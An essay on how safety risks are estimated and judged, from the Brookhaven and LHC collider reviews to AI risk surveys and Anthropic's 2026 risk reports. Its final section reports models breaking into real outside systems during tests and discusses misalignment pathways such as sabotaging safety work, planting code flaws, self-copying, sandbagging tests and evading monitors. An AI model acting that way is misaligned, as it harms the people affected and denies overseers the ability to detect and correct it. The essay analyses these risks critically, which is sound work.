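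Other arguments about the end of the world would be a better comparison, though there are few. The Brookhaven review misstated its black hole ratio by a factor of more than a billion, ignored the selection effect, and assumed that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, an assumption that theorists disputed two years later. On this record, the chance that a safety report contains some mistake is much higher than one in a thousand. Yet none of these mistakes is known to have made Brookhaven's collider unsafe. Ord and colleagues' account of Castle Bravo is also mistaken, but they were right that the physicists had badly misjudged the explosion.

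Both unknown terms must therefore use the same definition of "not A". If "not A" includes every mistake, P(not A) is high but P(X|not A) must be very low, since most mistakes are harmless. If it includes only mistakes that destroy the case for safety, P(not A) is much lower and P(X|not A) may be higher. Multiplying the rate of all mistakes by a probability of disaster that applies only to the worst ones would exaggerate the danger. Johnson comes close to doing this when he uses error rates of one in ten and one in 100 as a guide to the maximum risk from the LHC, although he adds that a flawed safety assessment would not make the collider dangerous.

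Nobody can measure P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. It is easier to think about if we start before anyone has written a report. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a collider is dangerous. If it is, any argument that rules out the danger must contain a mistake. Suppose also that if the collider were dangerous, experts would have a one in a thousand chance of convincing everyone with a mistaken argument, but if it were safe, they would nearly always find a convincing argument. After reading such an argument, this person should put the danger at about one in a million, the same as Ord and colleagues' result.

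Someone applying the correction would still need to judge how plausible the danger was beforehand, and how often experts argue convincingly that something is safe when it isn't. Retraction rates do not measure how often this happens. The error may be more common among experts who want a project to go ahead, because they may look less hard for mistakes in a conclusion they like.

Different people can also put very different numbers into the same argument. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about threats to human civilisation or survival. Two of the sources used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, compared with a factor of a thousand for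 the correction in Ord and colleagues' example.

### Pencils, dragons and self-doubt

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everyday actions such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping one will not destroy the world, and even a tiny chance of argument failure may be unacceptable when everyone's life is at stake. But they note that nobody has proposed a plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two unknown risks cancel out.

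This reply works for pencils but not for colliders, because physicists had described specific ways in which a collision might be dangerous, and nobody had described the danger of leaving a collider switched off in comparable detail. According to Johnson, Stephen Hawking claimed that the LHC was vital if humanity was not to stultify and eventually die out, but this is far vaguer than a theory of black holes in extra dimensions. The formula does not specify how plausible a mechanism must be to upset the balance, so that remains a matter of judgement.

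Some physicists mocked the LHC's critics with a version of the pencil objection. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist in Princeton, said there was a minuscule chance that the collider would make dragons that might eat people. In quantum mechanics, almost any event has some tiny probability. Johnson calls this a straw man, since the critics had pointed to particular theories about what the collider might produce.

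Ord and colleagues also defend their method by saying that it uses only a weak form of decision theory, so it could mislead people only if decision theory itself were flawed, which would be "very big news". This reply is much weaker, because people can apply a correct formula to bad numbers, and philosophers already disagree about how to treat very small chances of enormous losses. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested ignoring probabilities below about one in a million. Someone who followed him could accept an LHC risk several times higher than the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

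The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose that their method has a 90 per cent chance of being so badly flawed that people should take safety reports at face value. The two answers in their example, one in a billion and one in a million, then average out to

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is a tenth of their corrected figure but still a hundred times the report's. The reply succeeds, because doubt about the method does not restore confidence in the original estimate. But anyone who names a higher risk can use the same arithmetic. Suppose a critic with no evidence puts the chance of disaster at one in 100, and a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the critic is right. The reader's estimate then has to be at least one in 10,000, however good the safety report is.

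### Probabilities without evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this kind of reasoning in debates about the far future. Some writers argue that reducing the risk of extinction has enormous value because humanity might survive for millions of years. They often add that a 1 per cent chance of such a future is enough to give the reduction enormous expected value. Thorstad objects that they have not given evidence to justify even 1 per cent.

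He points out that anyone can invent high-stakes stories about the future. Most of these stories contradict one another, so they cannot all have a probability of 1 per cent, and nearly all of them must have a far lower one. His deliberately silly example, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks anyone who gives a strong and implausible claim more than a negligible probability has to argue for it, and cannot do so by pointing out how much is at stake.

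Thorstad's complaint, though not about colliders, applies to the least supported number in Ord and colleagues' argument: P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. They wrote that it would be "overly bold" to put this below 0.15 per cent without a substantive argument. By Thorstad's reasoning, the burden of proof falls on whoever puts it that high. Suppose the LHC safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If P(X|not A) is 1 per cent, the expected deaths come to 6,500. If it is one in 100 million, they come to less than a hundredth of one death. An invented figure could therefore make the same experiment look intolerable or harmless.

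Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad criticised, replied that sceptics also need reasons for their very low probabilities and cannot treat them as the default. He is right, because someone who sets P(X|not A) at one in 100 million without evidence has also made up a number. Thorstad's objection still shows that the formula cannot produce a reliable risk estimate without evidence about what happens when safety arguments fail. But his objection does not make the report's original figure reliable, because the evidence that scientists make mistakes does not depend on anyone's guess about P(X|not A).

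### Second arguments and independent checks

The unknown part of the risk never disappears, but a second argument can reduce it. The person who began with a one in a thousand chance of danger lowered it to one in a million after reading a convincing argument for safety. If someone then offers another argument that is equally reliable and shares no assumptions with the first, the estimate falls to about one in a billion, because the collider could be dangerous only if the experts had made a second undetected mistake.

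That calculation fails if the arguments share a weakness. If a mistake in one would mean a one in ten chance of a mistake in the other, the estimate falls only to one in ten million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's three-layered argument about black holes because each layer addresses some of the doubt left by the previous one, although the layers share some assumptions.

Different checks catch different mistakes. A second group that repeats a calculation can catch slips in arithmetic or programming, but if it uses the same model, it will usually repeat that model's mistakes. Using a different model can reveal what the first one left out, and sometimes a measurement can replace an assumption, as the Oak Ridge experiment did for nitrogen. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a risk model on smaller and more common accidents where possible, since people can compare those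 predictions with what happened. Following Calogero, they suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but offer no measurements to support this.

Checks can also be wrong. The 11 per cent figure for flawed statistical results came from a 2004 paper by Emili García-Berthou and Carles Alcaraz. They also reported that the last digits of statistics in *Nature* were unevenly distributed, and took this as a sign of careless rounding. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng 2006) showed that they had used a test for continuous quantities, although a last digit can only be a whole number from 0 to 9. With a suitable test, the unevenness was no longer statistically significant. This mistake did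 not affect the 11 per cent figure, but Jeng thought many of the errors behind that figure were minor. For instance, three of the 21 faulty p-values in *Nature* came from one table that apparently gave "0.001" instead of "less than 0.001".

Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)^3*, then collected another 190 p-values from *Nature* and found that the last digits were unevenly distributed after all. They thought this was probably caused by a preference for publishing striking results, not by careless rounding. They also admitted that everyone involved, including themselves, had missed another statistician's point that the digits would be unevenly distributed even if nobody made mistakes.

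Readers had opened the original article online more than 25,000 times before Jeng pointed out the faulty test. He could identify it only because the article's data were public, which Phillips and colleagues say is rare. The atmospheric ignition report stayed secret until 1973, so critics could not check its calculation for more than 26 years.

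## How small a risk was acceptable, and who decided

Accepting a safety argument still leaves the question of whether the estimated risk is low enough. Compton reportedly would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the risk of catastrophe was above three in a million. The physicists who assessed Brookhaven's collider had no agreed limit to compare their bounds with. In a paper circulated in 2000 and published in 2004, Kent wrote that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

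### From bounds to expected deaths

Kent multiplied the published bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The result is the largest number of expected deaths that each bound leaves open:

| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron collisions at an older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, if strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
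| Starlight, if they destroy stars slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at the older energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron collisions at the new collider's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent argued that a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, is not trivial when everyone would die together. Risk analysts generally assume that losing many lives at once is at least as bad as losing the same number one at a time, and that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss. If both assumptions are right, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

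He then imagined that the collider was certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation leak. He was sure that no government would have approved it, whatever the scientific benefits, and guessed that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths. Even one expected death corresponds to a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and only the first bound in the table is lower.

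Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN theorists behind the supernova argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. It would be absurd as a forecast, because these figures are upper bounds. The true risk may be zero, and Kent thought it was exactly zero if current theory is right. But Kent was testing the narrower claim that the bounds were reassuring enough without theory. He asked whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound. If they wouldn't, they need an argument besides the bound.

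### A limit borrowed from radiation safety

To find out what limit would be consistent with other public policy, Kent looked at British rules for the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, he scaled the stricter figure to the whole population:

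10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Dar and colleagues' supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is two million times Kent's limit. The looser figure would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound would still be far above it.

The limit becomes far stricter if future generations count. Suppose ten billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each for a century. Destroying the planet would then prevent about 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people alive today, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year. Kent called this calculation crude and admitted that it was open to dispute in many ways, starting with who bears the loss when people are never born. He noted that the radiation board wanted future people to have at least as much protection as those alive now. But the board was concerned with people who will exist and might get cancer, so its rule doesn't settle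 whether preventing someone's existence harms them.

The cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay meets even this limit, bounding the risk at about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ a year after correcting for the observer selection effect. The strangelet bounds are far too weak to meet either limit, so the case for safety had to rest on theory. The main difficulty is then that the theoretical argument may be unsound. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, the argument can meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of catastrophe, given that the argument is unsound, is below 10⁻¹¹. It is hard to see how anyone could show that.

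One objection Kent discussed is that he ignored the benefits of research. He replied that people would reject 120 certain deaths even after taking the benefits into account. He conceded that physics might lead to a discovery that saves enormous numbers of lives, and that the chance of this might not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. That could justify taking the risk, although it would not make the risk negligible. Another objection is that such strict limits would halt much of human activity. Kent thought it was too early to say so, because nobody had tried hard to meet them. He believed that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have lowered the Brookhaven bounds considerably.

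Some people involved in policy at both laboratories favoured what they called the asteroid test. A memo to Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, discussed it three months before the review was revised. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so asteroids already pose an extinction risk of perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. Supporters of the test considered a smaller man-made risk acceptable. The supernova bound narrowly fails the test. Kent rejected the test itself, arguing that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He pointed out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but an industry could not justify killing 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that this hardly changes the total.

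### The comfortable margin

Jaffe and his three colleagues had judged their own bounds much more favorably. In the first version of their review, from 1999, the lunar bounds were ten times weaker than in the table, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They wrote that even the last two left "a comfortable margin of error". A 10⁻⁴ chance of killing six billion people amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. Johnson points out that American regulators often act on a one in a million chance of a single death, although they sometimes tolerate higher risks when the benefits are large.

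Kent thought that the four must have been confused, and in a note added in 2015 he guessed that they had mistaken evidence against near-certain disaster for evidence against any serious risk. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would by their calculation have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk of that size. For the usual 95 per cent confidence, all the lunar bounds would have to be three times higher, and the 60,000 expected deaths in the table would become 180,000.

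Dar and colleagues made a related mistake. From an annual bound of one in 500 million, they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were as high as their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time would be

1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Johnson compares this to saying a house will be safe for a century when it stands on land that floods once a century. The Brookhaven reviewers then made their own error by describing the supernova bound as 10⁸ times lower than safety required. At 10⁸ times that bound, the risk would be 20 per cent a year, and the Earth would probably be destroyed within five years.

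After Kent wrote to them, the reviewers posted a revised version on 19 May 2000. They refined the lunar calculation, which lowered each bound tenfold, and removed the word "comfortable". They also said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable or to weigh the probability of disaster against its consequences. Calogero noticed that they had also dropped their closing claim to demonstrate that cosmic rays provide "ample reassurance" against a strangelet disaster. The revised version relied on theory instead.

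Kent accepted this as an adequate scientific correction, but it came late. He understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version. The public had also heard the first version. On 6 October 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory announced in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* that the panel had found "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. Two distinguished physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, repeated the panel's reassuring conclusions in *Nature*. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek a new authorisation or tell the press that the argument had changed. Brookhaven's website still linked to the first version in April 2003, and Johnson found that it still referred to the 1999 report in January 2016.

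Officials would probably have approved the collider a second time, because the first version of the assessment already contained the theoretical argument and the overall verdict did not change. But any who had approved it because they believed natural collisions had already shown it was safe would have had to decide whether they trusted a theory about matter that nobody had seen.

### The people who judged

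Marburger chose the Brookhaven panel himself. Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks in 2004, observed that each of the four members either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. Dar and his colleagues had a less direct interest. They did their analysis at CERN, which was preparing a similar experiment, and Johnson suggests that a delay at Brookhaven could have led to one at CERN. In 2008, CERN relied mostly on its own staff to assess the LHC's safety.

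Neutral experts would have been hard to find. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Johnson cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists and described a close community whose members want to get to know those they haven't met. Anyone able to find a mistake in a collider's safety case is therefore likely to have friends who work on the collider.

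Kapusta, a nuclear theorist who had recently joined one of the LHC's experiments, thought the Brookhaven panel had been fair. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and its two theorists had not written a paper together before, and physicists relish attacking one another's calculations. This gives some assurance that the members would catch each other's mistakes, but it doesn't address Posner's complaint that all four wanted the collider to run.

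Kapusta agreed with Posner that ordinary people have no intuition for subatomic physics. Calogero went further and wrote that only experts can reliably evaluate such risks, but he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment, and a rival team to argue that it was dangerous. He was not seriously worried about the collider, but it disturbed him that colleagues seemed to care more about how their words affected the public than about complete objectivity. He also wondered how much money had been spent on estimating the danger, and wrote that he would be puzzled and disturbed if it was less than a few per cent of the cost of the experiments. Posner proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. Kapusta called Posner's perspective legitimate and liked his idea of teaching more lawyers about science, but drew a milder lesson, that physicists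 should communicate better with the public.

Robert Jaffe, who chaired the panel, described the laboratory's dilemma to MIT's student newspaper in August 1999, while the panel was still at work. People would accuse Marburger of not caring about safety if he ignored an "absurd" safety question, but they would conclude that there must be a problem if he appointed a panel. Jaffe was right that an investigation can lend weight to a baseless fear, but this question had some basis. Glashow and Wilson, who accepted the panel's conclusions, called it "a fair concern", and within weeks of the panel's report Dar and colleagues had found a serious flaw in its argument about the Moon.

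CERN's physicists learned from this episode to avoid numbers. Johnson describes a talk that John Ellis gave to colleagues in August 2008, after which an audience member congratulated him on "very wisely" not having used the word "probability". Ellis agreed. He added that after Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the risk from the LHC at no more than one in 50 million, he obtained a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Dar and colleagues had calculated the same figure as a ten-year bound for Brookhaven, so Rees may have been repeating a limit for a different machine.

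Ellis had reason to be wary, because people do mistake bounds for estimates. But without a figure, no outsider could repeat Kent's multiplication, and the verbal assurances became stronger as they passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. CERN's safety group, which relied on their paper, wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger". The outside scientists who reviewed the group's work for CERN then called it "proof" that the LHC was safe.

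### A secret report and a public one

In a June 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and threats to human survival, compared the Brookhaven review with the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their classified report for other scientists, with unexplained technical terms, and listed their remaining doubts at the end. The Brookhaven reviewers began with six pages for the general public and put the physics into eighteen pages of appendices. Yudkowsky thought Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had wanted to find out whether the air could burn, while the Brookhaven reviewers had written "a work of public relations" whose answer everyone knew in advance. He quoted a 2002 interview in which Jaffe said that no scientist who understood the physics had ever thought the collider posed the slightest threat.

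Yudkowsky did not fear the collider, and he largely excused its reviewers. He blamed the public's readiness to punish scientists for admitting any uncertainty, which means that even asking about a danger puts a whole field's funding at risk. He concluded that an honest assessment is now possible only if the project is secret and the public will not see the report for fifty years.

The contrast is real, but he overstates it. He writes that the 1946 report does not begin with conclusions, yet its abstract states that a chain reaction in air is impossible. He also quotes the report as leaving a "distinct possibility" of some more complicated kind of burning, but Kent quotes the same passage with the word "distant". The report was not disinterested either, since Teller, one of its authors, was promoting the hydrogen bomb. It was also written a year after Trinity, too late to stop the first test.

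Secrecy also had a drawback that the comparison leaves out. No outsider could correct the 1946 report while it stayed classified, but the Brookhaven reviewers published theirs and had to withdraw its worst claims within eight months. A reader of the blog objected that a secret assessment can't help society decide which risks to take, because society never learns the result. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to solve this and claimed only that a classified analysis was better than none.

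### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner first sued to stop Brookhaven's collider in San Francisco in May 1999, two months before Marburger convened the panel. He asked for an injunction to halt the project, and the government invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Wagner sued again in New York in March 2000. In a sworn statement supporting the San Francisco case, H. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer, called the reliance on supernovae "wholly faulty". Johnson reports that neither suit led to any meaningful review of the risk.

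Courts in the US and Europe rejected challenges to the LHC without deciding whether it was safe. In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy and other participants in federal court in Hawaii to try to stop the project. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. CERN itself has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, according to *The Black Hole Case*. Opponents therefore turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which refused in August 2008 to order an emergency halt. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a separate complaint in 2010.

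American law makes such cases especially difficult. One statute lets people sue the government for negligence, but only for money after the harm has happened, and not over decisions that an agency had discretion to make. Another lets courts review the rules that agencies write for others, but barely covers an agency's own experiments. No other agency regulates this research, because the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, supervises its own safety. In the 1990s, members of Congress proposed giving that job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A task force at the commission argued that this would end a conflict of interest, but the plan stalled.

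A court in Hawaii weighed probabilities in 1997, when opponents tried to stop NASA from launching Cassini, a spacecraft bound for Saturn with 33 kilograms of plutonium to power its instruments. The judge refused an injunction. Cassini was due to fly past the Earth in 1999, and NASA put the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere at less than one in a million. NASA's environmental report implied that such an accident would cause about 5,000 deaths from cancer, so expected deaths were less than 0.005. One critic suggested 40 million deaths, which would raise that upper limit to 40.

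NASA had estimated the chance that a software error would send Cassini off course at three in a trillion. Cassini passed Earth safely in August 1999, but a few weeks later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in the Martian atmosphere because part of its software used English units instead of metric ones. A judge in 1997 could easily have multiplied NASA's figures together, but could not have known that one of them was far too low.

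### What a judge could examine

Johnson therefore proposes that judges who cannot assess the physics should examine how the physicists reached their conclusions and what might have influenced them. In *The Black Hole Case* he suggests that a court ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether the assessors might have been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence might have affected them. In his later work he adds that courts should look at an organisation's culture, its internal politics and who has power over whom. Judges should also consider how complicated the safety argument is. Bias is unlikely to change the result of simple arithmetic, but it can influence each of the many choices of model and data in a long argument.

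Johnson also recommends comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. His main example is Lisa Randall, a particle physicist who called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent". Writing about the 2008 financial crisis, she warned that even unlikely events need attention when the damage could be great, and that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. She admitted that she did not quite know how to reconcile this with her trust in the LHC's experts. The comparison is less damaging than Johnson suggests, because someone can reasonably believe that physicists understand protons better than bankers understand markets. A judge could use it to check whether Randall applied the same standard to both, but not to assess the danger from black holes.

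The rest of his method has the same limitation. The Brookhaven reviewers had a stake in the collider and misjudged their own bounds, and a judge could have established both facts without learning any nuclear physics. Those facts would be good grounds for ordering a new assessment by other people, but weaker grounds for banning the experiment, since people with a stake in a conclusion are often right about it. Johnson's test would also count against almost any large experiment, because the people who understand it best usually want to carry it out.

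A judge would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which an American appeals court stopped a coal company from mining in a way that might make a railway line collapse. The judges said a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". If courts applied that rule literally, nobody could run a railway or a collider.

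## What AI risk estimates rest on

A judge who had to set a risk limit for AI would have no agreed estimate to compare with it. Published estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, or permanently takes control from it, range from about 0.1 to 90 per cent. Leading AI companies often use words such as "low" instead of a percentage. People disagree partly because they rely on different evidence and partly because they answer different questions.

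### Surveys and forecasting panels

In late 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 per cent of those they contacted took part, 2,778 in all. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

| Cause and period in the question | Median answer | Average answer |
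|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |

If people die out because they cannot control AI, then AI has caused their extinction, so the probability in the last row should be no higher than the one in the first. But the median in the last row was twice as high. This does not necessarily mean that any respondent was inconsistent, but a median that doubles when the question gets narrower is a rough guide at best. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

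In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, exchange arguments for months with 80 experts on threats to humanity. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity over a five-year period, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent. The institute later held a long debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Afterwards, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

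Superforecasters earned the name by accurately forecasting questions that were settled within a year or two. Their record on AI is worse. Those in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, but their estimates of the danger could still be right.

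Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because some experts don't know the arguments that worry their colleagues.

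The median estimate in a survey on AI risk sums up what a group of people believed on a certain date about systems that did not yet exist. It does not rest on counted failures or an established theory. Other researchers can repeat the survey, but they can't check whether a median of 5 per cent was right.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had argued with Kent about the Earth's formation date, asked AI companies to replace such impressions with calculations. Before building a superintelligent AI, he wanted each company to calculate its Compton constant, the probability of losing control of that AI. His own figure of about 90 per cent came from the model he had built with Engels and other colleagues, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

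This is also an estimate, but it applies only if someone builds a superintelligence and relies on that kind of supervision. Grace's respondents were not told to assume either. Suppose a respondent accepted Tegmark's 90 per cent, saw a 10 per cent chance that both conditions would be met, and saw no other danger. That person would have answered 9 per cent, which is close to the survey medians. Much of the apparent gap between Tegmark and other researchers could therefore come from these conditions.

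The model is public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation or change its assumptions, but they can't test it on a superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that results from today's systems apply to one should move from 90 per cent towards their earlier estimate, which for most of Grace's respondents would be much lower.

### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new laws increasingly use these documents to hold the companies to account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports on systems it is already using or selling, so these reports are go-ahead assessments like the Brookhaven review.

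In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it called the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought would be unacceptable with more capable models. In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

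Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers two systems, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. It considers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most systematic. Anthropic counts a model as misaligned if its processing includes anything that could affect what it does and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company wrote for it.

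Anthropic lists eight ways in which such a model might contribute to a catastrophe. It might, for example, do deliberately poor work on safety research, plant flaws in computer code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself to computers outside the company. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is then

probability that it exists × harm it would do if it did × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

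The company judges these factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and widespread | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, but only in particular situations | Not rated separately | Low | Likely |

Two further claims cover what the table leaves out: that the list of eight pathways is good enough, and that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

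In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the argument claim by claim. By his account, Anthropic concluded that the claims implied a "very low" risk from the eight pathways, but rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. He agreed with the final rating, though he found several of the arguments weak.

The formula multiplies factors rated in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so its product has no numerical value. Anthropic's staff therefore have to judge the product as well as the factors. Nobody can multiply a result of "low" by the world's population to get expected deaths, as Kent did with the Brookhaven bounds, or compare it with the 5 per cent in Grace's survey.

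The ratings are also hard to compare. In February Anthropic's description of the threat included "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, Mowshowitz notes, honest mistakes and sloppy code no longer counted. The rating rose even though the definition was narrower, so the increase might have been larger if the definition had stayed the same. Anthropic had also rewritten the capability thresholds for biological weapons and automated research that it uses to decide how dangerous a model is. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he would rather they kept to it even when that seems silly.

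### Whether anyone would notice

Most of the August argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to get around human oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment, but this is reassuring only if its staff would have noticed any that existed. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first did.

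Anthropic's evidence comes from tests in which the models did badly at complicated reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they were doing. But a model able to hide its abilities might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

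The claim that safeguards would probably prevent harm depends on a misaligned model trying more than once, many of its attempts happening where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring catching at least one of them, and staff then stopping the model. Repeated attempts give the argument much of its strength. If monitors had an independent one in two chance of catching each attempt, the chance of their missing all ten out of ten would be about one in a thousand. But they would miss all ten if the attempts appeared only in records that nobody searched.

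Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The outside partner that built the tests had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins, but the search missed a whole set of records. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth break-in from January.

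In the fourth, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system in January. Anthropic did not know about this when it rated Opus 4.6's risk "very low but not negligible" in February.

The company then scanned 481 million records and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is fairly good evidence that there were no other break-ins of this kind. The search is weaker evidence about misalignment that does not involve the internet, because the scan looked for signs such as web addresses.

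A second gap was in the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how these filters were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded its February verdict. In both cases the safeguard failed because people had set something up wrongly, and no model had to hide anything. The failures therefore weaken the claim about safeguards more than the claim about covert capabilities.

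Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The remaining measures differ on how much the model improved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capabilities, or perhaps a month of progress. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

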